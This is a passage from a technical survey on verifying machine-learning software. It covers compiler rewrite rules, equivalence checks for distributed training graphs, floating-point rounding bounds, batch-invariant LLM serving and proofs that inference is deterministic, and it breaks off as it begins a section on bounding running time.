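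| Lean model of PTX | People and AI, checked by Lean | Branches that depend on data; atomic operations; delayed writes | Rounding; undefined behaviour; whether the program finishes |
| ProofWright | AI-written annotations and proofs | Memory and thread safety; element-wise operators | Equivalence for most other operators |

The methods also differ in how much of the tool people have to trust. The trusted parts of Racer include its algebra software and its templates for standard functions. A compiled logarithm, for example, is a long series of bit operations and multiplications that approximates log(x). Racer recognises the series and replaces it with the exact logarithm, so a wrong template could hide an error. With LARK and the Lean model of PTX, Lean's kernel checks the proof, so people mainly have to trust the model of the GPU and the specification. LARK's developers measured the operations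 in their model against real GPUs, but an AI agent wrote the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, and its agreement with PyTorch has been tested, not proved.

For all the methods that work on PTX, the proof applies to the running kernel only if NVIDIA's final compiler and the hardware are also correct. A proof about one GPU kernel also doesn't establish that a model server uses it in the right place. For example, vLLM's rotary embedding code correctly implements the pairing that GPT-NeoX models use, so a proof against a GPT-NeoX reference would have succeeded. But vLLM mistakenly ran the same code for GPT-J, which pairs the numbers differently.

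## Can a compiled or distributed model be proved equivalent to the original?

Only a proof that covers the whole model, not just one GPU kernel, can reveal that vLLM used the wrong rotary embedding for GPT-J. Such a proof can compare computation graphs, which describe a network as operators that pass tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions) to one another, as ONNX files do. The graph of `layer` has three nodes, which multiply W by x, add b and replace negative results with zero.

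Before a large model runs, a compiler rewrites its computation graph to make it faster, and a parallelisation framework divides the graph among several devices. Neither should change the output.

### How a compiler rewrites a graph

Compilers use rewrite rules, which replace one piece of a graph with another that needs less computation and should give the same result. XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks, has hundreds of these rules in a component called the algebraic simplifier. One rule applies to the running totals of a list that repeats the same number c. The totals are c, 2c, 3c and so on, so the compiler can multiply c by [1, 2, 3, …] instead of adding.

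The rule is mathematically correct, but XLA applied it to a case it doesn't cover. A program took the list [1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75], converted it to integers, which cuts each entry to 1, converted it back to floating point, and computed the running totals. The result should be [1, 2, 3, 4]. XLA skipped the conversions because the list started and ended in the same number format, so the compiled program returned [1.75, 3.5, 5.25, 7].

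*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents found this bug. The agents' testing of XLA for TPUs, Google's AI chips, led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 fixes are under review. Most of the 142 bugs produced wrong numbers without any error message, partly because Cano and colleagues steered the agents towards such bugs. XLA's regular test suite runs well over a million tests per pass, but it still missed silent errors. After one compiler update, a customer's evaluation metrics dropped by a factor of 100. Researchers were already looking for such errors in 2024 with PolyJuice, which rewrites a graph into equivalent forms to find compilers that treat them differently.

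### One rule, proved for all sizes

*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves rewrite rules automatically. One of the rules taken from XLA replaces a "dynamic slice" with a more efficient plain slice. Both operators cut a piece out of a tensor Y. A dynamic slice takes a start B and a length L, while a plain slice takes a start B′, an end E and a step size P, and stops just before E. For Y = [10, 20, 30, 40, 50], the dynamic slice with B = 1 and L = 3 gives [20, 30, 40], as does the plain slice with B′ = 1, E = 4 and P = 1.

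The rule has three preconditions: B′ = B, E − B′ = L and P = 1. For a Y with one dimension, the proof is short:

1. The dynamic slice has L entries. With a step size of 1, the plain slice has E − B′ entries, which is also L.
2. Entry a of the dynamic slice is Y[B + a].
3. Entry a of the plain slice is Y[B′ + P·a], which equals Y[B + a] because B′ = B and P = 1.

The proof doesn't depend on the contents of Y or on a particular size, so it holds for all contents and sizes. The preconditions are necessary. With a step size of 2, for example, the plain slice would be [20, 40].

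The proof above covers tensors with one dimension (rank 1), and it extends to higher ranks. If the two sides of this rule disagreed for a tensor with five dimensions, they would read from different positions along at least one of them. Keeping only that dimension would give a rank-1 counterexample, which the proof rules out. TensorRight uses this kind of reasoning to find a rank that is sufficient to check for each rule, then passes the remaining cases to an SMT solver.

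Rank 1 is not always enough. Arora and colleagues constructed a rule that holds for every vector but fails for matrices. Along each dimension, the left side keeps the first half of the entries, rounded up, and the right side keeps every second entry. Both sides then set an entry to zero if all its indices are at least 1, counting from zero.

| Input | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] → [1, 0] | [1, 3] → [1, 0] |
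| [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6], [7, 8, 9]] | [[1, 2], [4, 5]] → [[1, 2], [4, 0]] | [[1, 3], [7, 9]] → [[1, 3], [7, 0]] |

In a vector, only the first entry survives, and both sides of the rule keep it. In a matrix, the rest of the first row and first column also survives, and the two sides differ in those entries. Testing the rule only on vectors would miss the error, but TensorRight finds it because this rule requires checking both vectors (rank 1) and matrices (rank 2).

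Arora and colleagues could express 121 of 175 rules from XLA's algebraic simplifier in TensorRight's language and proved 115, almost all of them in under a second. PET, the best earlier automatic tool in their comparison, could express 18. Proofs can also justify more general rules. XLA's developers had restricted a rule about padding in convolutions, and a comment in the code says they had chosen not to consider the general case. Arora and colleagues used TensorRight to prove a more general version.

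TensorRight cannot express operators such as reshape, whose result depends on the order of the numbers in memory. It also proves a rule as written in TensorRight's own language, so the C++ code that applies the rule in XLA could still be wrong. Cano and colleagues report such a bug in how XLA writes a number into a vector. XLA may label the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and replace the entry whose label matches the requested position. If the program gave the position as an 8-bit integer, XLA stored the labels in 8 bits too, and 8-bit labels repeat after 256 entries. In a vector of 300 numbers, a write to position 5 therefore also overwrote position 261. TensorRight uses unbounded integers for positions and sizes, so a proof would not reveal this bug.

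Even perfect rewrite rules would remove only some of the bugs. In Cano and colleagues' data, 25% of the defects were in XLA's simplifiers and rewrites. Another 43% were in the code that turns the finished graph into instructions for the chip's main processing core.

### Proving the compiler or checking its results

One way to cover all of this is to prove the entire compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did for C. Later compilations then need no proofs of their own, but the compiler proof is very long and must be extended for each new optimisation. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, considered this impractical for the software that trains large models. That software includes compilers, GPU kernels and communication libraries, some of which depend on opaque code from hardware vendors, and new techniques appear quickly. AI may make such proofs more practical. Cano and colleagues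 cite Axon, a 2026 compiler project that uses Lean and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

The alternative to proving the compiler itself correct is translation validation, in which a separate checker compares the graph before and after each compilation. The checker has to verify only one result at a time, and developers can change the compiler's internals without redoing a proof. However, the check has to run whenever users compile a new model or configuration. The checker may also fail to prove that a correct result is equivalent to the original, and someone then has to find out whether there is a bug.

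Checkers of this kind exist for models divided among many devices, where the original graph serves as the reference implementation.

### Splitting the layer over two devices

A model with 405 billion two-byte weights takes up 810 GB, so it normally runs on several devices. One way to divide a layer is by the columns of W. In the running example, W = [[1, −2, 3], [0, 1, −1]] and x = [1, 2, 3]. Device A gets the first two columns of W and the first two entries of x, and device B gets the rest.

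- Device A computes [1·1 − 2·2, 0·1 + 1·2] = [−3, 2].
- Device B computes [3·3, −1·3] = [9, −3].
- The sum is [6, −1]. Adding b = [0, 0] and replacing the negative number with zero gives y = [6, 0], as before.

This works for any W and x because the devices only divide the terms of one sum:

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ = (sum over A's columns) + (sum over B's columns).

An all-reduce adds the partial results and gives every device the total. If a programmer omits it, each device continues with its own partial result, [0, 2] on device A and [9, 0] on device B. If these are the car's scores for braking and driving on, device A outputs "drive on" and device B outputs "brake".

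Another mistake is to add the bias b on each device before the all-reduce, so that the total includes it twice. With b = [0, 0], this makes no difference, and a test on the original example passes. With b = [1, 2], the error appears:

| Version | b = [0, 0] | b = [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | [6, 0] | [7, 1] |
| No all-reduce, device A | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| No all-reduce, device B | [9, 0] | [10, 0] |
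| Bias added on both devices | [6, 0] | [8, 3] |

A symbolic comparison finds the second mistake without anyone having to pick a value of b that exposes it. Before the final step, the two formulas differ by b, which is nonzero for some inputs.

Mistakes like these are common. Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs specific to parallelisation in the commit logs and issue reports of Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, three training systems. Such bugs can go unnoticed for weeks of training because the loss still looks plausible and people expect small numerical differences between divided and undivided runs.

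### TrainVerify

Lu and colleagues' tool, TrainVerify, compares a model's single-device graph with the plan for running one training step on thousands of GPUs. The plan covers the forward pass, the backward pass that computes gradients, and the weight update. nnScaler, the training framework that produces the plan, also records how each tensor relates to its pieces, for example whether the pieces are copies, parts to join or partial results to add. For the divided layer, nnScaler would record that the two partial products add up to Wx.

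A formula for the whole model would be far too long for an SMT solver, so TrainVerify splits both graphs into stages and checks each stage separately. It cuts the graphs where it has a record of how their tensors correspond. If every stage turns matching inputs into matching outputs, the complete graphs match.

TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Like Racer, it needs to check only a few entries of a matrix product because they all share one formula. Each sum must keep at least two terms so that there is an addition to check. Lu and colleagues proved that equivalence for the shrunken tensors carries over to the full-size ones.

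TrainVerify detected all 14 known bugs reproduced from the three training systems, each within a minute. It also found several classes of faulty plans in nnScaler. In one class, the plan divided a long text among devices but did not divide the table of position encodings to match, so each device encoded its part as though it were the start of the text.

The largest plan that TrainVerify verified was for Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs. Verification took 8 hours on a machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 TB of memory, a short time compared with weeks of training. Supporting new operators means rewriting them in symbolic form, which took Lu and colleagues 32 hours for 40 operators.

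nnScaler generates both graphs, so TrainVerify can miss a mistake that nnScaler makes while reading the model's code. TrainVerify also doesn't apply directly to Megatron-LM, whose programmers write the parallel code by hand instead of generating it from a graph.

### Scalify

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster checker called Scalify. It groups expressions known to be equal in a data structure called an e-graph. Rewrite rules add new expressions and merge groups, but never delete anything. If the outputs of the original and distributed graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

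Scalify also has rules for tensors spread over several devices. If W and x are split along the dimension over which the product sums, one rule marks the result as "partial", and another marks a partial tensor as complete after an all-reduce. In both faulty versions of the layer, a device adds the complete bias to a partial product. Scalify has no relation for that addition, so the proof stops there and the tool reports the line of code. It found real cases of a missing all-reduce this way.

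It can also catch errors in the order of numbers. Suppose a tensor holds three tokens each from prompts a and b, in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃. A programmer who reshapes it directly into two rows gets [a₁, b₁, a₂] and [b₂, a₃, b₃], which mixes the prompts. Reshaping it into three rows of two and then swapping rows and columns correctly puts each prompt in its own row. Both results have the same shape, so the mistake causes no error message. Zulkifli and colleagues describe a bug of this kind in Amazon's software for running language models on its own AI chips.

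Zulkifli and colleagues reproduced 19 known bugs, and Scalify detected 17 of them. It also found five new bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks. The two known bugs it missed, one of which involved the KV cache, arise outside the graph.

| Tool | Model | Devices | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Llama 3 8B | 512 GPUs | 12 minutes |
| TrainVerify | Llama 3 405B | 8,192 GPUs | 8 hours |
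| TrainVerify | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 GPUs | 9 hours |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 cores | 48 seconds |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1 405B | 32 cores | 2 min 37 s |
| Scalify | Mixtral 8x22B | 32 cores | 3 min 1 s |

Scalify ran on an ordinary six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. It is fast partly because it treats a divided tensor as one object and reuses its result when a model repeats a layer. Its times are not directly comparable with TrainVerify's, because TrainVerify checked complete training steps, while Scalify checked only inference, on far fewer devices. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days for the 405B model, but Lu and colleagues measured 8 hours.

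In exchange for speed, Scalify can fail to prove that a correct graph is correct, and its users must trust rules that its developers wrote by hand in about 6,500 lines of code. A wrong rule could make it accept a wrong graph.

Neither tool checks the translation from graph to machine code. In an example from Cano and colleagues, a program measures rounding error by converting x to 16 bits and back, then subtracting the result from x. The optimised graph still contained both conversions, but the machine code skipped them, so all 131,072 differences came out as zero. A proof in exact arithmetic would not have caught this even if it had covered the machine code, because without rounding the difference is zero.

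### Mixture-of-experts models and inference servers

When a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 or Mixtral has its sub-networks, called experts, on different devices, each device can add up the outputs of its own experts, and an all-reduce then adds the devices' totals. Scalify shows that these totals together contain the same terms as the single-device loop over all experts.

Developers sometimes change the calculation to save time. In distributed training of DeepSeek-V3, for example, a token can often reach only the experts on some of the machines, so the distributed model is not equivalent to the original. TrainVerify lets users check a version with unrestricted routing instead, but the resulting theorem is about a slightly different program from the one that runs.

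*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) extends equivalence checking to implementations of the same model in different frameworks. This kind of comparison could reveal vLLM's GPT-J error. Two frameworks may build the same model from different operators, so a fixed list of rewrite rules soon fails to cover the differences. The paper's system finds more rules during the check.

A proof that two graphs are equivalent doesn't cover the scheduling and caching in the server that runs them. Vosti, the verified server that Qin and colleagues built, covers these too, but it runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. Some of those models limit how many tokens an expert accepts at once, so one user's tokens can affect how another's are processed. Vosti's theorem, that a prompt's logits don't depend on the batch, would be false for such a model. Running Vosti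 on several GPUs would require a proof that the devices always add their partial results in the same order.

### TorchLean

All these tools compare two descriptions of a model. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) aim to use only one. Their framework, TorchLean, lets a programmer define a network in Lean in a style similar to PyTorch, then uses the same graph to run the network, train it and prove properties of it. A tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together.

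The numbers in the graph can have several meanings. They can be exact real numbers for proofs, intervals for bounds, or 32-bit floating-point numbers that follow a bit-by-bit definition written in Lean. George and colleagues proved four main results about these graphs:

- Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients for training, gives the correct derivative in exact arithmetic. This holds for any graph whose individual operators have correct derivative rules. For the first output of `layer` at x = [1, 2, 3], the gradient with respect to x is [1, −2, 3], the first row of W. Where an input to max(0, ·) is exactly zero, the derivative doesn't exist, and the theorem needs extra conditions.
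- If the inputs lie in given intervals, the intervals that TorchLean computes for the outputs contain every possible result. This is a way to prove robustness.
- The core operations of the 32-bit arithmetic defined in Lean give the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as no overflow, infinity or NaN occurs.
- The block-by-block calculation in FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, as a statement about the two mathematical definitions.

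These proofs do not cover the fast CUDA functions that TorchLean can call for matrix products, convolutions, normalisation and attention, or the NVIDIA libraries it uses, cuBLAS and cuFFT. They also do not cover Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, because Lean's kernel cannot reason about them. For each function outside the proofs, TorchLean records the operator it is supposed to match, but developers can only test or assume the match.

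Staying within the proved arithmetic is very slow. One step in the design of a small neural controller took George and colleagues about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the 32-bit arithmetic defined in Lean, roughly 80,000 times as long. Anyone who runs a larger model will therefore use the CUDA functions. The FlashAttention theorem doesn't cover TorchLean's CUDA version, which would need a separate proof with a tool such as TensorLean or LARK.

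## What does "same output" mean when arithmetic rounds?

Racer, Scalify and TorchLean's theorem about FlashAttention all assume exact arithmetic. Real processors round the result of almost every operation, so two programs that implement the same formula can return different numbers.

### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million), neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. The number 100,000,000 is one of them but 100,000,001 isn't, so the processor rounds it back to 100,000,000. The result then depends on the order of the operations:

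- (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Because of rounding, floating-point addition is not associative, so moving the brackets can change the sum. Longer formats have the same problem at larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that in 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

### Three grades of equivalence

A GPU kernel that splits a sum into tiles moves the brackets too. Claims that two programs are equivalent therefore come in three grades:

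- Exact equivalence: the outputs would be equal if every operation were exact.
- Bounded equivalence: for every permitted input, the outputs differ by no more than a proved amount.
- Bitwise equivalence: for every permitted input, the outputs have the same bits.

A proof of exact equivalence rules out mistakes in the formula, such as a missing term or a wrong index, however small their effect. It would miss faults that affect only rounding, such as the skipped 16-bit conversions in XLA's machine code.

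Bounded equivalence rules out every error larger than the bound, including overflow. With a bound of 0.0001, it would miss the InstanceNorm bug, which caused an error of 0.00002. A proof that also requires exact equivalence, as TensorLean's does, would catch it.

Bitwise equivalence rules out every difference between two outputs, down to the last digit and the sign of a zero. But it does not show that the reference is correct, so two configurations of attorch's faulty attention kernel could agree bit for bit and both be wrong. It also excludes many correct optimisations, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order usually rounds differently.

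Bitwise equivalence doesn't imply exact equivalence either. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to 1, so a program that computes this sum has the same output as one that returns 1, although the exact values differ.

### An error bound for a dot product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of dot products, like the sum over j in `layer`. Unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format, the hardware computes each addition or multiplication as the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u and the constant u depends only on the format. The standard bound on a dot product's rounding error follows from this.

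Take a row with three products p₁, p₂ and p₃ and no offset. The program computes

((p₁(1 + δ₁) + p₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₃) + p₃(1 + δ₄))(1 + δ₅).

Multiplying out, p₁ picks up three factors, (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₃)(1 + δ₅), one from its multiplication and two from the additions. In a dot product of length n, the first product goes through one multiplication and n − 1 additions, so it picks up n factors. Later products pick up no more than that. Together, n such factors differ from 1 by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is at most nu/(1 − nu) as long as nu is less than 1. This gives

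|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · Σⱼ |wⱼxⱼ|.

| Format | u | nu for n = 4,096 | Longest sum with a bound under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00024 | about 166,000 terms |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2⁻¹¹ | 2 | 20 terms |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 2⁻⁸ | 16 | 2 terms |

For 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most 0.024% of Σ|wⱼxⱼ|. In FP16, nu is 2, so the formula no longer applies. The bound (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 still holds, but it is about 6.4, or 640%. Even a bound of 100% is useless, because a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it. The formula gives 100% at 1,024 terms in FP16 and at 128 in bfloat16.

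GPUs usually multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. The product of two FP16 numbers fits exactly into 32 bits, so this brings the bound back to about 0.024%, plus one final rounding if the program stores the result in 16 bits. If the program instead adds the terms in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, the bound for pure FP16 drops to 0.64%, because each of the 4,096 terms goes through only 12 additions.

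The bound is also relative to the sum of the absolute values, which can be far larger than the answer. For (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸, it permits an error of about 24. The actual error is 1, which is as large as the correct answer. For long sums, the bound is usually pessimistic because positive and negative rounding errors partly cancel.

Applying such a bound to a real GPU requires further assumptions. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* describes proved error bounds for single operations, such as an addition or a square root. These bounds apply to a GPU only if its results match, bit for bit, those of the 32-bit arithmetic defined in Lean. Applying a theorem about a whole sum also requires knowing the order in which the GPU adds and whether it fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once.

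### Checking floating-point C code automatically

Verifiers for C can model 32-bit arithmetic exactly as the processor performs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works for neural networks. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 tasks in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. In each task, the verifier must decide whether a program satisfies a given property. Manino and colleagues established many of the right answers by construction or by trying every possible 32-bit input.

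One task concerns SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.00000286 is 0.93749994. The larger input is three steps of 2⁻²⁰ above 15. Adding 1 takes it past 16, where neighbouring representable numbers are twice as far apart, so the denominator rounds up and grows by four steps instead of three, which makes the quotient smaller.

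Manino and colleagues gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the tasks correctly, gave wrong verdicts on about 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. About 22% of all verdicts were therefore wrong.

CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but also reported 121 bugs that don't exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC solved 162 tasks without a wrong verdict. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they tested it without changing it.

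Size was the main obstacle. Verifiers solved an average of 42% of the tasks about single layers, but less than 10% in each category of complete networks and 3% for a set of small control networks.

Functions such as exp and tanh caused further problems, because the C language doesn't specify how a library must round their results. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of a maths library to these tasks, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts disappeared. Two other verifiers then produced more verdicts, but most of the new ones were wrong. The 2026 version of ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts, down from ten in the 2025 version, but it solved 114 tasks instead of 231.

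### Proofs about 32-bit GPU kernels

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, from October 2026, reports better results with AI agents and the proof assistant Lean. The agents wrote GPU kernels for 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five valid attempts at each. For each kernel, they tried to prove in Lean that it matches the PyTorch reference in 32-bit arithmetic. They also used VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, to try to prove its memory safety and freedom from data races.

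| Proved, of 30 problems | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence in Lean | 30 | 18 |
| Safety in VerCors | 23 | 23 |
| Both for the same kernel | 22 | 11 |

A kernel needs both proofs, because the Lean proof is about a sequential version of the kernel and assumes that the threads don't race. The safety proofs failed mostly for matrix multiplication, where the annotations are hardest to write. In one case, VerCors rejected a safe kernel until the agent added the sizes of the arrays.

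Proofs in 32-bit arithmetic expose differences that exact arithmetic hides. One agent implemented max(0, y) by replacing y with 0 only if y < 0. This is correct for real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, and −0 < 0 is false, so the kernel returned −0 where the reference returns +0. In another problem, GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's `fmaxf` to find the largest score in a softmax. This function ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number, while the reference passes the NaN on. The proof failed in all five attempts.

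The system treats the exponential and similar functions as opaque, so Lean has no information about their values. For the activation 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the proof shows that the kernel and the reference apply the same unknown function to −x, then perform the same addition and division. The theorem therefore holds for any function in place of exp. It applies to the running programs only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential, which they may not if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. When an agent replaced `expf` with CUDA's faster approximation `__expf`, Lean treated it as a different unknown function, and the proof correctly failed.

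This approach also limits speed. The specification fixes the order of additions in a matrix product, so a kernel that adds in a faster order generally can't pass.

### A verified network can fail when it runs

Most tools that prove robustness treat a network as a function on real numbers. Their theorems can be false for the program that runs. For example, give `layer` the following weights and offsets, where the first output is the score for braking and the second is the score for driving on:

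- W = [[1, −10⁸], [0, 0]]
- b = [10⁸, 0.5]
- x = [v, 1]

In exact arithmetic, the braking score is 10⁸ + v − 10⁸ = v, so a verifier can prove that the car brakes for every v between 0.9 and 1.1. But in 32-bit arithmetic, `layer` computes 10⁸ + v first, which rounds to 10⁸, so the braking score is 0 and the car doesn't brake. A GPU kernel that adds the two large numbers first would return v, so the same weights would make the car brake on one machine but not on another.

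Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this problem with existing verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They developed an efficient way to find inputs that disprove a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also constructed networks for which another type of verifier gives wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that these counterexamples were close to synthetic inputs, and it reports violations close to unaltered test images, within the distance that the verifier had certified as safe.

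However, rounding doesn't usually overturn a verifier's result. Manino and colleagues translated into C 208 properties for which verifiers working with real numbers had found counterexamples. In 206 cases, a counterexample also violated the property in the C program. They could not use this method to check the properties that the verifiers had declared safe.

One way to close the gap is to prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error. In the original braking example, the braking score stayed at or above 5.4 when each input moved by up to 0.1. The dot-product bound limits the rounding error of that score to about 0.000003, so the car still brakes in 32-bit arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for proofs that limit how quickly a network's output can change with its input.

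*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) applies this idea to systems that must stay safe indefinitely. In its example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v for the next T seconds. If the robot can only stop or move forward, any v with p − Tv ≥ 0 is safe in exact arithmetic. But at p = 1 metre, T = 1 second and v = 1 metre per second, the robot stops exactly at the wall, so even the smallest error that increases v causes a collision. Braking earlier only delays this, because small errors can keep pushing the robot forward and it can't back up.

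Their solution is to let the robot reverse and require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest permitted error. With δ = 0.01, the speed limit at 1 metre is 0.99, and at the wall the robot must back away. Engineers then prove that the network follows this stricter rule, and the tool Daisy chooses number formats that keep the program's rounding error below δ. Teuber and colleagues applied the method to cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. They found that a cruise-control strategy previously proved safe in exact arithmetic did not tolerate errors in its output.

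### Why a chatbot's answer can depend on other users

Rounding also explains why a language model can answer the same prompt differently even when the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab argued that the main cause is the changing load on the server, rather than the unpredictable timing of GPU threads, which many people had blamed (Willison, 2025). The load determines how many requests share a batch, and the batch size affects the order of additions.

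Suppose a GPU kernel has to add 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1. In a large batch, there is enough work for the whole GPU, and one group of threads adds the numbers from left to right. In a small batch, part of the GPU would be idle, so the kernel splits the sum between two groups:

- Large batch: ((10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸) + 1 = 1
- Small batch: (10⁸ + 1) + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

The exact answer is 2. In a real model the differences are much smaller, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the model then continues from different text.

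*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the batch affects the arithmetic in current servers. In the attention library FlashAttention-3, the number of parts a sum is split into depends on the batch. In mixture-of-experts layers, the settings depend on the number of tokens in the batch. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

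Measurements in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) support this explanation. With the batch size and text length fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits unless a GPU kernel used atomic additions, whose order depends on thread timing. Changing the batch size often changed a request's results even when its input stayed the same. This effect disappeared during prompt processing for prompts longer than 4,000 tokens.

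### Batch-invariant serving and its cost

*CoRun* (2026) defines a batch-invariant GPU kernel as one that gives a request the same output bits regardless of what else is in the batch and where the request is placed. Programmers achieve this by using the same tile sizes and order of additions for every batch. In doing so, they give up some of the work-splitting that keeps a GPU busy when there are few requests.

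vLLM and SGLang both offer modes based on such kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* recommends its mode for debugging and reinforcement learning, among other uses. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another recalculates the probabilities of their tokens for training. Xin and colleagues found that without special measures, the two agreed bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of the tokens, and in one experiment the training collapsed. With matching bits, it remained stable.

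Requiring bitwise-identical results can make a system much slower. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that reinforcement learning took 2.4 times as long when training and inference matched bit for bit. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when a single request needed reproducible output, because the whole batch then had to run on the slower kernels. Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token on several GPUs and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long.

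By late 2026, several projects had reduced this cost:

- Detent, the system built by Xin and colleagues, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and the batch affects the output only through the choice of kernel and its settings. Detent analyses the code that makes this choice and finds the fewest values it has to fix. For FlashAttention-3, three values are enough.
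- LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, checks them afterwards in a reproducible way and goes back if a token was wrong. Only requests that need reproducible output pay for the check.
- CoRun and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the shape of the batch fixed, so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order. When there are few requests, padding the batch to that shape wastes computation.
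- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, and calls their overhead minimal.

New kernels can bring the problem back. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published results of AI agents that write GPU kernels and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. Adding a checker to the agents' workflow raised the share of new kernels that passed from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed. Image generators have the same problem, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no published evaluation of a similar fix for them.

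### Proving that the bits don't change

Detent's guarantee depends on users supplying batch-invariant kernels, while Vosti's proof covers the kernels too. Qin and colleagues define a server as deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get identical bits at every output position that both reach.

The proof for a matrix product needs no theory of rounding. It compares two runs of the same kernel, one on a batch that includes a certain row and one on that row alone:

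1. The tile size depends on the size of the weight matrix and not on the batch, so both runs make the same number of passes.
2. Both runs start the row's running sums at zero.
3. In each pass, the new sums depend only on the old sums, the row's own input and the weights. All of these are the same in both runs, and the same operation on the same bits gives the same bits, however it rounds.
4. By induction, the final sums are identical.

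The cache's invariant is that every stored key and value vector is bit-for-bit identical to the one the model would compute by processing the same tokens from the beginning. Reusing a stored vector therefore can't change the output.

The attention proof assumes that the vectors of later tokens contain only finite numbers, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. The kernel multiplies these vectors by zero so that they have no effect, but this fails if they contain infinity, because zero times infinity is NaN.

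Vosti passed all 5,488 test comparisons on seven models. With one of its attention options on Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang's deterministic mode passed every test with different batches, but only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text token by token and processing it in one go. That option uses different algorithms for the two tasks, which shows why a proof that covers the whole server is useful. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than the standard modes and SGLang's deterministic mode.

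### Reproducible is not the same as correct

A batch-invariant kernel that always adds 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1 from left to right returns 1 every time, although the correct sum is 2. Conversely, a server can keep every answer within a proved error bound and still return different bits from one run to the next. Proving reproducibility is therefore separate from proving that a kernel matches its reference.

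Vosti's theorem also applies to only one configuration at a time. A different GPU, compiler version or number format may change the output bits. The theorem does not limit how long an answer takes, so a server that never replied would satisfy it.

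## How can running time be bounded in advance?

To rule out a server that never replies, one has to prove something about running time. People use the phrase "deterministic timing" for three different properties:

- Bounded duration: the program always finishes within a known time.
- Constant duration: the program takes the same time on every run.
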